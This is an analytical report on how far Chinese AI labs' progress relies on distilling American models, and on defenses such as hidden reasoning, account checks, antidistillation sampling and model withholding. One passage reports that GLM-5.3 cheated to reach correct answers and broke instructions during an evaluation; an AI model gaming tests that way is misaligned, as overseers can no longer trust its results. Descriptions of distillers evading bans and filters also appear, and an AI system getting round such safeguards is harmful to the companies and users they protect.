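In the essay, from January 2025, Amodei argues that V3 cost roughly what anyone should have expected. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months before the essay, so a new model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. He judges V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by enough to halve the expected cost again. By his estimates, then, it would be normal for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

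Amodei says only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which is compatible with $45 million, or eight times V3's published cost. But the argument is hard to test, because both the fourfold fall and the factor of two are his own estimates. With Ho's range of twofold to fiftyfold in place of his fourfold fall, V3 would be on trend if Sonnet had cost anything from about $22 million to $560 million. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls. His comparison is still evidence against the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions, since Sonnet's training had not cost billions.

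He was also right to call turning V3 into R1 "probably very cheap". In its *Nature* paper that September, DeepSeek put the additional cost at $294,000, about 5% of V3's. This figure again excludes the cost of the base model and earlier research.

Another of Amodei's predictions has held up less well. He expected that several companies would be able to make good reasoning models for only a short time, because the reinforcement learning behind them would soon become very expensive. Almost two years later, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba are still making them.

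### Open and closed prices in 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, by the makers of a weekly price index, puts the average discount for open models at 81%, based on 1,752 products from 44 vendors.

These discounts don't show how much a customer would save on the same work. A model that costs a quarter as much per token but uses twice as many tokens costs half as much per task. The closed labs also lower the price of abilities their earlier models had, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Sol. So a customer who doesn't need the newest abilities should compare Kimi with the cheaper closed models as well as the best one.

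Investors worry that good, cheap open models will destroy the leaders' profit margins. Cloutier and colleagues report that by August 2026 Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. But they preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests, partly because they liked the products Anthropic had built around its model.

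## How much of the catching up comes from distillation?

Distillation probably shortens the lag of the Chinese developers that use it, but nobody has measured by how much. A rough calculation, using Epoch AI's guess about how much compute distillation saves, gives a reduction of about three to eight months. Several people have looked for the effect in test scores and release dates and found patterns that fit it, but other explanations fit those patterns about as well.

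The US government gives distillation the largest role. In their September 2026 advisory, the three security agencies wrote that it is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop. In the Reuters story that AsiaOne carried, a US official called it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, is more cautious than the official, calling it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

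The dispute intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and said it performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5 (Gordon 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the model was so good that distillation could have contributed "at most to a relatively small degree" (*Kimi K3*). The head of Arena, whose coding leaderboard K3 had just topped, told The Information that the model challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by distilling American ones. But K3's quality doesn't show how Moonshot made it, and outsiders haven't seen the training data.

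The official's claim is also about why the gap narrowed, which is harder to explain than why it is short. If distillation helped followers by the same amount every year, it would keep the lag short without shrinking it. Distillation could explain the narrowing only if followers started using it more or getting more out of it. Lambert thinks it is plausible that they are getting more out of it, because Claude has become a much more valuable model to distill from since it got good at agent work. On the ECI, though, the lag has not clearly shrunk since 2023, so there may be less narrowing to explain than the official assumes.

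### Making up for a tenfold shortage of compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked in April 2026 how developers with a tenth of the leader's compute could compete. They could invent better methods faster than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or train on the leader's outputs. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

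Ho concludes that invention probably favors the leaders. Testing ideas takes compute, some improvements save more compute in large models than in small ones, and the richest labs can pay researchers the most. Google came up with the transformer and OpenAI with reasoning models, and both have plenty of compute. Poorer labs do have some advantages, because they have to economize and can try a risky design without wasting a training run as large as a leader's.

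Kimi K3, which came out three months later, doesn't refute him. Moonshot says that new designs, data and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. This is close to the threefold yearly gain that Ho and his colleagues had estimated for the whole field, so by its own figure Moonshot only kept pace with it.

Ho also doubts that copying methods is enough, mainly because the leaders can copy too. He considers distillation the most promising of the three approaches and offers three pieces of evidence about how much compute it saves:

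- The Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored as well on GPQA Diamond as ordinary models with several times more pretraining compute. On the MATH benchmark, the ordinary models needed at least a hundred times more.
- Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound.
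- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Yet when people compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini, they preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

From this he guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a single narrow skill.

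The evidence is thin, as he says himself. Olmo 3 needed less data and the mini models needed fewer parameters, but neither saving converts neatly into compute. The 56% figure may overstate how good GPT-5-mini is, since the raters in Gudibande and colleagues' experiment also liked confident answers and missed the errors in them. Moonshot or MiniMax would probably save less than these examples suggest, because DeepSeek and OpenAI distilled their own models.

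### What 400 billion tokens can do

Anthropic's February count of exchanges can be used to estimate roughly how much text the Chinese labs collected. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, most of them collected by MiniMax. Ho's estimate for MiniMax alone is lower, at about 100 billion.

Lambert helped build Olmo 3, which used 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, and he thinks ten times as much would have been reasonable. He concludes in Interconnects that the text from Claude could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. But he doesn't call it a crucial factor, partly because the best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts.

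Lambert expects DeepSeek's recorded use of Claude to have had a negligible effect on its next model. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. That is small next to MiniMax's total, but DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only 4.3 billion tokens, and the s1 team taught a model to reason with a thousand examples, so the low volume doesn't prove that the effect was small. Lambert's better argument is that the traffic looks like an experiment by a small team that most of DeepSeek's researchers probably didn't know about. Anthropic's count leaves out anything DeepSeek collected from OpenAI.

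MiniMax made almost 90 times as many recorded distillation exchanges as DeepSeek. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* judged DeepSeek V4 to be probably the strongest Chinese model at its release, narrowly ahead of Moonshot's and Zhipu's. DeepSeek may have had more chips or better researchers than MiniMax, but its lead despite far fewer exchanges is still hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation is the main thing separating good Chinese models from bad ones.

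A researcher at the AI company Zyphra puts more weight on reinforcement learning than Lambert does. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come afterwards, when it practices on tasks a program can check. The hard parts of that stage, which a lab has to learn to do itself, are building varied tasks, stopping the model from cheating on them and grading it reliably.

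Moonshot's recipe for K3 seems to fit this description. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes by outsiders on the website Hugging Face, Moonshot fine-tuned the model, used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions, and merged them through on-policy distillation. K3's teachers in that last step were Moonshot's own models, but the notes can't rule out that some of the initial fine-tuning data came from Claude.

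### From a compute shortage to a lag in months

A simple calculation turns a saving in compute into a saving in time. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that a model's capability depends only on effective compute, that both sides' effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and that the follower has *R* times less than the leader. The follower catches up with the leader's present level after *t* years, where *g*^*t* = *R*, so

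lag in years = ln *R* / ln *g*.

If hardware provides fourfold growth a year and better methods provide threefold, *g* is 12. A tenfold shortage then means a lag of ln 10 / ln 12, or 0.93 years, which is about 11 months. Now suppose distillation makes each unit of the follower's compute worth *d* times as much. The formula becomes

lag in years = ln(*R*/*d*) / ln *g*.

With *d* = 3, the lag falls to 0.48 years, or about six months. The table varies the assumptions.

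| Compute shortage | Yearly growth | No distillation | *d* = 2 | *d* = 3 | *d* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 12-fold | 11.1 months | 7.8 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| 5-fold | 12-fold | 7.8 months | 4.4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 20-fold | 12-fold | 14.5 months | 11.1 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| 10-fold | 6-fold | 15.4 months | 10.8 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| 10-fold | 40-fold | 7.5 months | 5.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

Distillation saves ln *d* / ln *g* years, regardless of the size of the shortage. At twelvefold growth a year, a factor of three saves any follower 5.3 months, and factors from two to five save 3.3 to 7.8 months. The same factor saves less time when progress is faster. In the last row, which uses Ho's more recent guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year, a factor of three saves only 3.6 months.

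The size of the compute shortage is also uncertain. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says the United States has roughly ten times as much computing capacity as China, although the shares in its chart, 77% and 12%, imply a ratio closer to six. It adds that the total can mislead, because a country with fewer chips can still put enough of them into one model. Lambert adds that Chinese labs have had fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their compute for training. If the shortage for a lab's best model is fivefold, the lag would be 7.8 months without distillation, compared with the average Chinese lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025.

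Running the calculation backwards from the lag shows how much help followers would have needed. With a tenfold shortage and twelvefold growth, a lag of seven months implies that something multiplied the follower's effective compute by 2.3. For a lag of four months, Epoch AI's average for open-weight models in early 2026, the factor is 4.4. Distillation could account for roughly all of this if its effect is Ho's "several-fold". But the factor also includes the effects of published methods, a larger share of compute for training, and scores inflated by tuning to public tests. With fortyfold growth, a seven-month lag implies a factor of only 1.2, which leaves almost nothing for distillation to explain.

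### What followers would use instead

All these figures measure distillation against doing nothing in its place. A follower that lost access to Claude would look for a substitute, and if the substitute was any good, the loss would be smaller than the figures suggest.

The newsletter Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, argues that these labs distill because they lack good data. American labs pay companies such as Scale and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has no comparable industry, and one team told the author that the local vendors it tried were too unreliable to be worth the money. Zyphra's researcher describes the American practice as distilling from humans. He thinks China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, but its labs use Claude because it is cheaper and easier.

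Distillation also saves compute directly. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it is attractive because the American model solves a hard problem once, in one expensive query, and the Chinese team can keep the solution and reuse it for training. Lambert points out that a lab that has money but can't buy enough chips can use an API to run its queries on an American company's chips, which is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of them.

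Interconnected expects a complete cutoff to be only a temporary setback, because a data industry is far easier to build than an advanced chip industry. The calculation suggests this is partly right. A follower that lost a threefold benefit would need about five months of growth before its new models matched its old ones. It would then improve as fast as before, but it would stay 11 months behind instead of six until it found a replacement.

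Interconnected also predicts that the independent labs would suffer most, since Alibaba and ByteDance can train on data from their other businesses. But Anthropic's largest count by far, 28.8 million exchanges, is for operators affiliated with Alibaba, so labs with a large parent company evidently still have reason to distill.

### Skills that the teacher won't show

One way to detect distillation is to compare skills that followers can copy with skills they can't. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so followers can't easily collect Claude's answers to them. A model that got most of its ability from Claude should be good at ordinary coding and much worse at hacking. scaling01 proposed this test in July 2026, along with a similar one for chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge.

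Kimi K3's results seem to fit what distillation would produce. It was close to the best models on general coding, but it scored 32% on the American and British institutes' test using browser flaws, against 76% for the leading American models. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to UK AISI / CAISI. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the tests measured skills that a paying customer could hardly have extracted from those models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the results therefore support the accusation of distillation.

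They support it only a little, because followers also lag on things that no filter blocks. By Epoch AI's measurements, open-weight models are about as far behind at assembling furniture as at hacking, and Anthropic doesn't block people from asking Claude about furniture. Whatever causes the furniture lag may cause the hacking lag too. A lab that hadn't trained its model much on hacking would also get the same results. K3's trouble with the simulated attack could also come from the length of the task, since AISI says it can't tell whether models stall there because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of what they're doing over a long task.

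Other tests show smaller differences:

- AISI found GLM-5.2 only four months behind on short hacking tasks, which is no more than the usual lag.
- The nonprofit SaferAI found the same model a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.
- Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 solved tasks from a set of long attack scenarios that no model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models had first done so in early 2026.

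The White House claimed in an April 2026 memo that models built through unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer reliably true, and gave GLM 5.1's hacking ability as an example. If he is right, either Zhipu distilled hacking skills despite the filters, which would make the test unreliable, or it developed them itself, which would mean that distillation explains less of the catching up.

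A stronger test would compare skills that appear in Anthropic's logs with skills that don't. If Moonshot collected answers on computer use and data analysis but not on chess, its next model should improve more at those two skills than at chess. The result would still be hard to interpret, because a lab tends to collect data on the skills it is already working hardest to improve.

### Timing and access

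If distillation matters, followers should improve soon after a better teacher model appears. K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic first released Fable 5. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, counted from July 1 instead and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record. His point is a fair reply to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule out late fine-tuning on Fable's outputs or the use of earlier Claude models.

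scaling01 looked for a date when Chinese progress became suspiciously fast. On the Intelligence Index, the Chinese labs have improved faster than the American ones since some time between August and October 2025, even though they have less compute. The difference remained after a correction for the index's upper limit, which makes further progress harder for whoever is ahead. But there is no such catch-up on the ECI. scaling01 lists other possible causes, including the ease of following a known path, training aimed at popular tests, and the choice of the two fastest-growing Chinese labs for the comparison. If distillation had sped up Chinese models in general, the ECI should show it as well. The pattern fits help with particular skills better, whether that help came from Claude or from practice on similar tasks.

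Cutting off access would be more informative, but there hasn't been a clean cutoff. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios predicted in the April memo that foreign models built on distillation would not hold up as American companies got better at detecting it. Three months later, Moonshot released the Chinese model that came closest to the frontier that year. That would be evidence against his prediction if Moonshot had lost access by then, but the American agencies say it was distilling Fable 5 at the time.

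A slowdown in 2027 would not show how much of the catching up comes from distillation either, because Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to chips in November 2026. Researchers could partly separate the two causes by comparing Chinese labs with each other. A chip shortage should hurt all of them, while a crackdown on distillation should hurt those that relied on it most.

### Training with and without a teacher

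The most direct evidence would come from training the same model twice, once with a rival's outputs and once without. DeepSeek did something close to this with two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. The one trained on R1's outputs did far better at competition mathematics than the one trained by reinforcement learning alone.

A teacher seems to matter much less for a large model, because R1-Zero was trained without any worked solutions and did almost as well as the finished R1 on the same competition. Zyphra's researcher adds that Microsoft has since trained a model to reason without using another model's traces. He doubts that Microsoft removed every such trace from its data, because the web is now full of them. The same doubt applies to R1-Zero, whose base model had seen pages written by OpenAI's models.

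These cases show that a well-equipped lab can train a model in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, without a teacher model. They are weaker evidence about agent work, which is what Moonshot, MiniMax and the Alibaba-affiliated operators allegedly wanted from Claude. For agent work, a lab has to build realistic tasks and reliable graders before it can start reinforcement learning, and a few thousand good demonstrations may save it months. Moonshot could find out how many months by fine-tuning one of its base models with and without the outside data, which would take far less compute than a second full training run.

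## Can a lead last without secrecy?

A lead of several months can last without secrecy if the leader has something followers can't copy, such as a large compute advantage. Secrecy can add a few months, and it matters most between companies with similar resources. So far, the leaders' defenses have made copying harder but haven't stopped it. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, but by its own account, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills followed within six months.

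### The argument for hiding everything

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A company that sells access to its model shows the outputs to anyone who pays, including rivals.
2. Rivals can catch up by using those outputs and the methods that the company publishes.
3. Therefore a lead in models lasts only if the company hides both.

Nobody can sell a model's answers without showing them, so sales do expose outputs. But the company decides how much to show.

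A leader's outputs and methods help its rivals. Distillation probably saves Chinese followers some months, and OpenAI's short announcement of o1 was enough for other labs to build their own reasoning models. But rivals also do original research, and training gets cheaper every year, so they would keep improving even if the leader hid everything.

The conclusion goes too far, because a leader that keeps improving can stay ahead even if followers catch up with each of its models in turn. American companies have sold access to their models for years, and no Chinese model has yet led the ECI. This is good evidence that a lead can survive selling outputs, but weaker evidence that it can survive disclosing methods, since the same companies were hiding most of theirs.

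### How much secrecy can add

A steady lead can come from compute, feedback from a company's own users, or working faster than everyone else. Compute is the easiest of these to measure. The United States has about five times as much as China, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security.

The earlier calculation of the lag, with its fourfold yearly growth from hardware and threefold from better methods, also works for secret methods. A follower with *R* times less compute that learns each new method *s* years late reaches the leader's present level after

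lag in years = (ln *R* + *s* × ln 3) / ln 12.

Each month of secrecy adds about 0.44 months (ln 3 / ln 12) to the lag, rather than a full month, because the follower's hardware keeps improving while it waits for the method. In the middle row of the table, distillation triples the follower's effective compute.

| Follower | Learns methods at once | Six months late | A year late |
|---|---|---|---|
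| A tenth of the compute, no distillation | 11.1 months | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| A tenth of the compute, with distillation | 5.8 months | 8.5 | 11.1 |
| Equal compute, no distillation | 0 months | 2.7 | 5.3 |

A leader with ten times the compute would stay almost six months ahead even if it published every method and let rivals distill its models. Without a compute advantage, it would have no lead unless it kept something secret or worked faster. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are probably closer to this second case when they compete with one another, so each has more reason to hide its methods from the other two than from Moonshot.

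The calculation assumes that followers can use a method as soon as they hear of it, which overstates how quickly they can catch up. It also takes the compute advantage as given. If China obtained many more chips, the American lead would depend much more on secrecy.

### Reasoning traces, accounts and detection

The first way companies protect outputs is by showing less of a model's reasoning. Claude, GPT and Gemini models return a summary instead of the full trace, so followers don't see the worked solutions. Summaries cost little to produce, and they also help stop a model from revealing passwords it has memorized. But customers and outside researchers can no longer check how the model reached its answer.

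Companies also check who their customers are. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes impostors used most. Honest students and small firms now face more checks before they can use Claude. Just Security reports that new accounts have replaced banned ones within hours, so the benefit seems limited.

Detection relies on patterns in account activity. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for careful data analysis from coordinated accounts are suspicious, even though a single such request would look innocent. Anthropic's greatest success with this approach was finding MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. This gave Anthropic an unusually good view of the campaign, but millions of exchanges had already taken place by then.

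Distillers are rare among a company's customers, which makes detection difficult. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million accounts, it flags 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. More than nine in ten flagged accounts belong to honest customers, so the company can't ban them all. It has to investigate further or respond more mildly.

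Refusing outright to answer works better when the subject is narrow. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering many cybersecurity questions, and they reportedly defeated a rival developer's attempt to use it to improve its own model's hacking skills. The safeguards also block security professionals who have good reasons to ask. A company can accept that for hacking, but it could hardly refuse to help with ordinary programming.

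### Answers that make poor training data

Some researchers have tried to let customers read a model's answers while making them useless for training. The best-known method, from *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), changes how the model picks each token.

The company doesn't know what model a distiller will train, so it uses a small model as a stand-in. It also makes a second copy of the stand-in and shifts the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, then training on that token would tend to push a student in the same harmful direction. The method estimates the harm as

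harm = (log *p*(worse copy) − log *p*(stand-in)) / ε,

where ε is the size of the shift. The teacher then draws each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log *p*(teacher) / *T* + λ × harm).

*T* is the temperature, and λ sets how strongly the method favors harmful tokens. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens equal probability at a temperature of 1. If λ × harm is 1 for one and 0 for the other, the teacher picks the harmful one 73% of the time, though the sentence may read just as well with either.

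Savani and colleagues tested this with a seven-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen model as the stand-in and a Llama model as the student. Training on the teacher's text could make the student worse even when the teacher still got 70% of its answers right. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only once its accuracy had fallen to 20%. The result is encouraging because the student came from a different model family than the stand-in.

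The method takes a lot of compute, since the company has to run the stand-in model twice for every token. It also makes the answers worse for everyone who receives them. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) found that it also sometimes produced nonsensical tokens. They propose a defense that takes less compute and that a company would use only on accounts it suspects.

Their method changes the teacher's writing style. They collect pairs of answers to the same questions, one normal and one in a peculiar style, and average the difference in the model's activations (the numbers it computes to produce each token). When a suspect account sends a request, the company adds this average difference to the activations, in proportion to their size, and the model writes in the peculiar style. The four styles are rambling thought, an irrelevant digression, a wrong approach that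 the model later corrects, and dense jargon. The answers stay mostly correct, but the students learn less from them.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume the company already has a way to detect distillers. With the detector in the example above, most people who received digressions and jargon would be honest customers, and they wouldn't know why the model's answers had become tiresome.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that summaries and antidistillation sampling largely stop protecting a model if the follower then trains its own with reinforcement learning, as any serious developer would. They tested this only on mathematics and on students with at most three billion parameters, so the defenses might work better for large models or agent work. But a company that wanted more protection would have to leave information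 its customers need out of its model's answers, such as the steps of a proof. Javaheri and colleagues think companies would do better to look for suspicious sets of requests than to alter individual answers.

### Keeping methods inside the company

The leading labs already publish little about how they train their best models. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked what it would take to keep these methods from leaking in other ways. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways an adversary could obtain a method. The experts considered many of the routes that rely on people, such as careless conversations and conference talks, highly feasible even for adversaries with few resources.

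Methods are hard to protect because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable ones are also quick to explain. The experts thought that an overheard phone call could have given away the central idea of the transformer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to protect.

They also distinguish between methods that outsiders can infer from a product and those they can't. Rivals could see what a reasoning model was as soon as OpenAI released one, but a subtle training trick may not be visible from outside. Keeping a method unpublished therefore protects its details better than its basic idea, as happened with AlphaFold 2.

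The RAND report describes five levels of security. The lowest two are ordinary good practice. At the third, the company also runs programs to detect disloyal staff and divides up its network. At the top two levels, researchers work in isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, know only the parts of a project they need, and accept limits on their travel and communication. Some of these measures may require government help.

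Such rules would slow the research they protect. In the calculation above, learning methods six months late sets a follower back 2.7 months. But if security rules slowed the leader's work on methods by a tenth, the leader would lose about half a month of its lead every year to a rival that didn't depend on it for ideas. That loss would cancel the 2.7-month benefit in five years, or in one year if the rules halved the leader's pace.

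Secrecy also stops being useful when someone else makes the same discovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" to mean the time until a method loses its special value, which they put at weeks to years. DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar reasoning models within two days of each other, so either company would have gained very little by hiding its basic approach from the other. If a lab can tell which few methods are likely to keep it ahead for years, it would therefore do best to save its strictest secrecy rules for those.

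### Securing the weights

A rival that stole a model's weights would catch up with that model the same day, because it could run and adapt it without doing any research. In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* to give developers and governments a common way to describe how well a lab protects its weights. The report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and defines five levels of security, according to a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote it.

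The talk *Security*, published by the research group FAR.AI, explains that a lab at the first security level can stop amateurs, one at the third can stop professional criminals and disloyal employees, and one at the fifth can withstand a government that has made it a top target. The talk adds that developers now keep weights mainly in data centers but sometimes still on researchers' own machines.

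Weights are easier to guard than methods in one respect, because a company can keep them on a small number of servers. Stolen weights also lose their value faster than a stolen method. They give a rival one model, which goes out of date as the leader releases better ones, while a method can improve every model the rival builds from then on. But a rival without enough chips and engineers may get little from the method and could still use the weights.

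A lab needs to protect both its methods and its weights, since someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it. But securing the weights doesn't stop paying customers from learning from the model's outputs. Weight security can prevent a sudden loss of the lead, but it doesn't change the usual lag of four to seven months.

### Withholding a model: Claude Mythos Preview

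Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic gave them $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI.

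Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. If withholding a model slows followers down, they should have taken longer to match Mythos Preview than to match models that anyone could buy.

At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on Anthropic's website that models with comparable abilities "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They meant Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which can also turn a software flaw into a working attack on its own. Zhipu unveiled the model in August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety checks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The model therefore arrived about five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

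| Closed model | Access | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | On sale | GLM-5.2, on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | On sale | GLM-5.2, on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Selected organizations | GLM-5.3, according to Anthropic | About 5 months |

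The first two rows come from AISI. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Withholding Mythos Preview made no visible difference in these figures.

However, GLM-5.3 may not have fully matched Mythos Preview. Epoch AI places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier in hacking stood six to seven months earlier. If that is counted back from mid-October, when Epoch published the comparison, GLM-5.3 is level with the frontier around the time Mythos Preview was announced. If it is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model is only level with the frontier early in the year, before Mythos Preview existed. In that case, followers took longer to match Mythos Preview than the table suggests, and perhaps still hadn't done so by October.

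*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but the model broke the instructions in a separate evaluation. Anthropic also has an interest in warning people about GLM-5.3, which competes with its own models. But Anthropic's announcement concedes that the advantage it had given its partners was over, and a company would have little reason to exaggerate such a loss.

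The comparison is also a poor test of secrecy, because the ability was on sale long before GLM-5.3 appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the other model behind that April's jump in hacking ability, to its paying customers 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, so Anthropic could not have kept the ability scarce on its own. Anthropic began selling Fable 5, with safeguards, in June. According to SC Media, by the summer OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had outscored Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can build attacks.

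It is also unclear whether Zhipu needed outputs from other companies' models. Zhipu credits GLM-5.3's gains to more reinforcement learning on the same base model as GLM-5.2. The American security agencies say it had also collected a lot of text from GPT-5.5. If Zhipu's account is right, Anthropic could not have delayed GLM-5.3 much by withholding Mythos Preview. If the agencies are right, OpenAI's sale of access to GPT-5.5 may have helped Zhipu more than Anthropic's decision slowed it.

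The limited release did give defenders some time. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the repair. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* asks how much of the most important software people can repair in a few months, and which flaws they will never fix.

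Some people gave up on the approach early. On June 26, Uren (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies were warning about the spread of AI hacking, and took them to believe that nobody could still keep these abilities out of the wrong hands. Around the same time, the technology chief of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that open-weight models still couldn't do the most important things Mythos Preview could. If he was right, defenders had about two more months than Uren's headline implied.

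Unauthorized users may also have gotten around the restriction. Anthropic was investigating claims that they had in the month of the launch, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

### What Washington has done

The US government has mostly tried to help companies defend themselves, and has prepared penalties but not imposed many. In his memo of April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House promised to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, help the companies coordinate, and develop good practices with them. He also said the government would explore ways to hold the foreign developers accountable, but did not commit to any particular penalty. A day later the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message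 to Beijing.

On April 15, members of Congress had introduced a bill with more definite consequences, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later, but it still had to pass both houses. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains how it would work. The executive branch would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted the abilities of American models, and would publish a list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to restrict exports to those companies, and the president could choose to freeze their property.

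Just Security supports this discretion because the president could offer to hold off if the Chinese labs stopped. It concedes that sceptics have good reason to doubt the threat, because earlier American responses to intellectual property theft achieved little. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that the White House add specific penalties and address Chinese labs' access to advanced chips as well as distillation.

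OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong to an industry group through which they can warn each other about distillation, but they have held back because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to share. In 2014 the American antitrust agencies announced that companies could share information about cyberattacks, and Just Security suggests the agencies could say the same about distillation.

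The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies watch for suspicious accounts and usage, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share information with other model developers and cloud companies. Sharing information seems the most promising, since a campaign spread over several companies may look small to each of them. Altering answers depends on detecting distillers accurately, and the experiments so far give little reason to expect it to stop a follower with plenty of compute.

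In October, members of both parties proposed a bill that would have NIST, the government's standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) again recommended sharing information about threats and penalizing those who extract American models' abilities.

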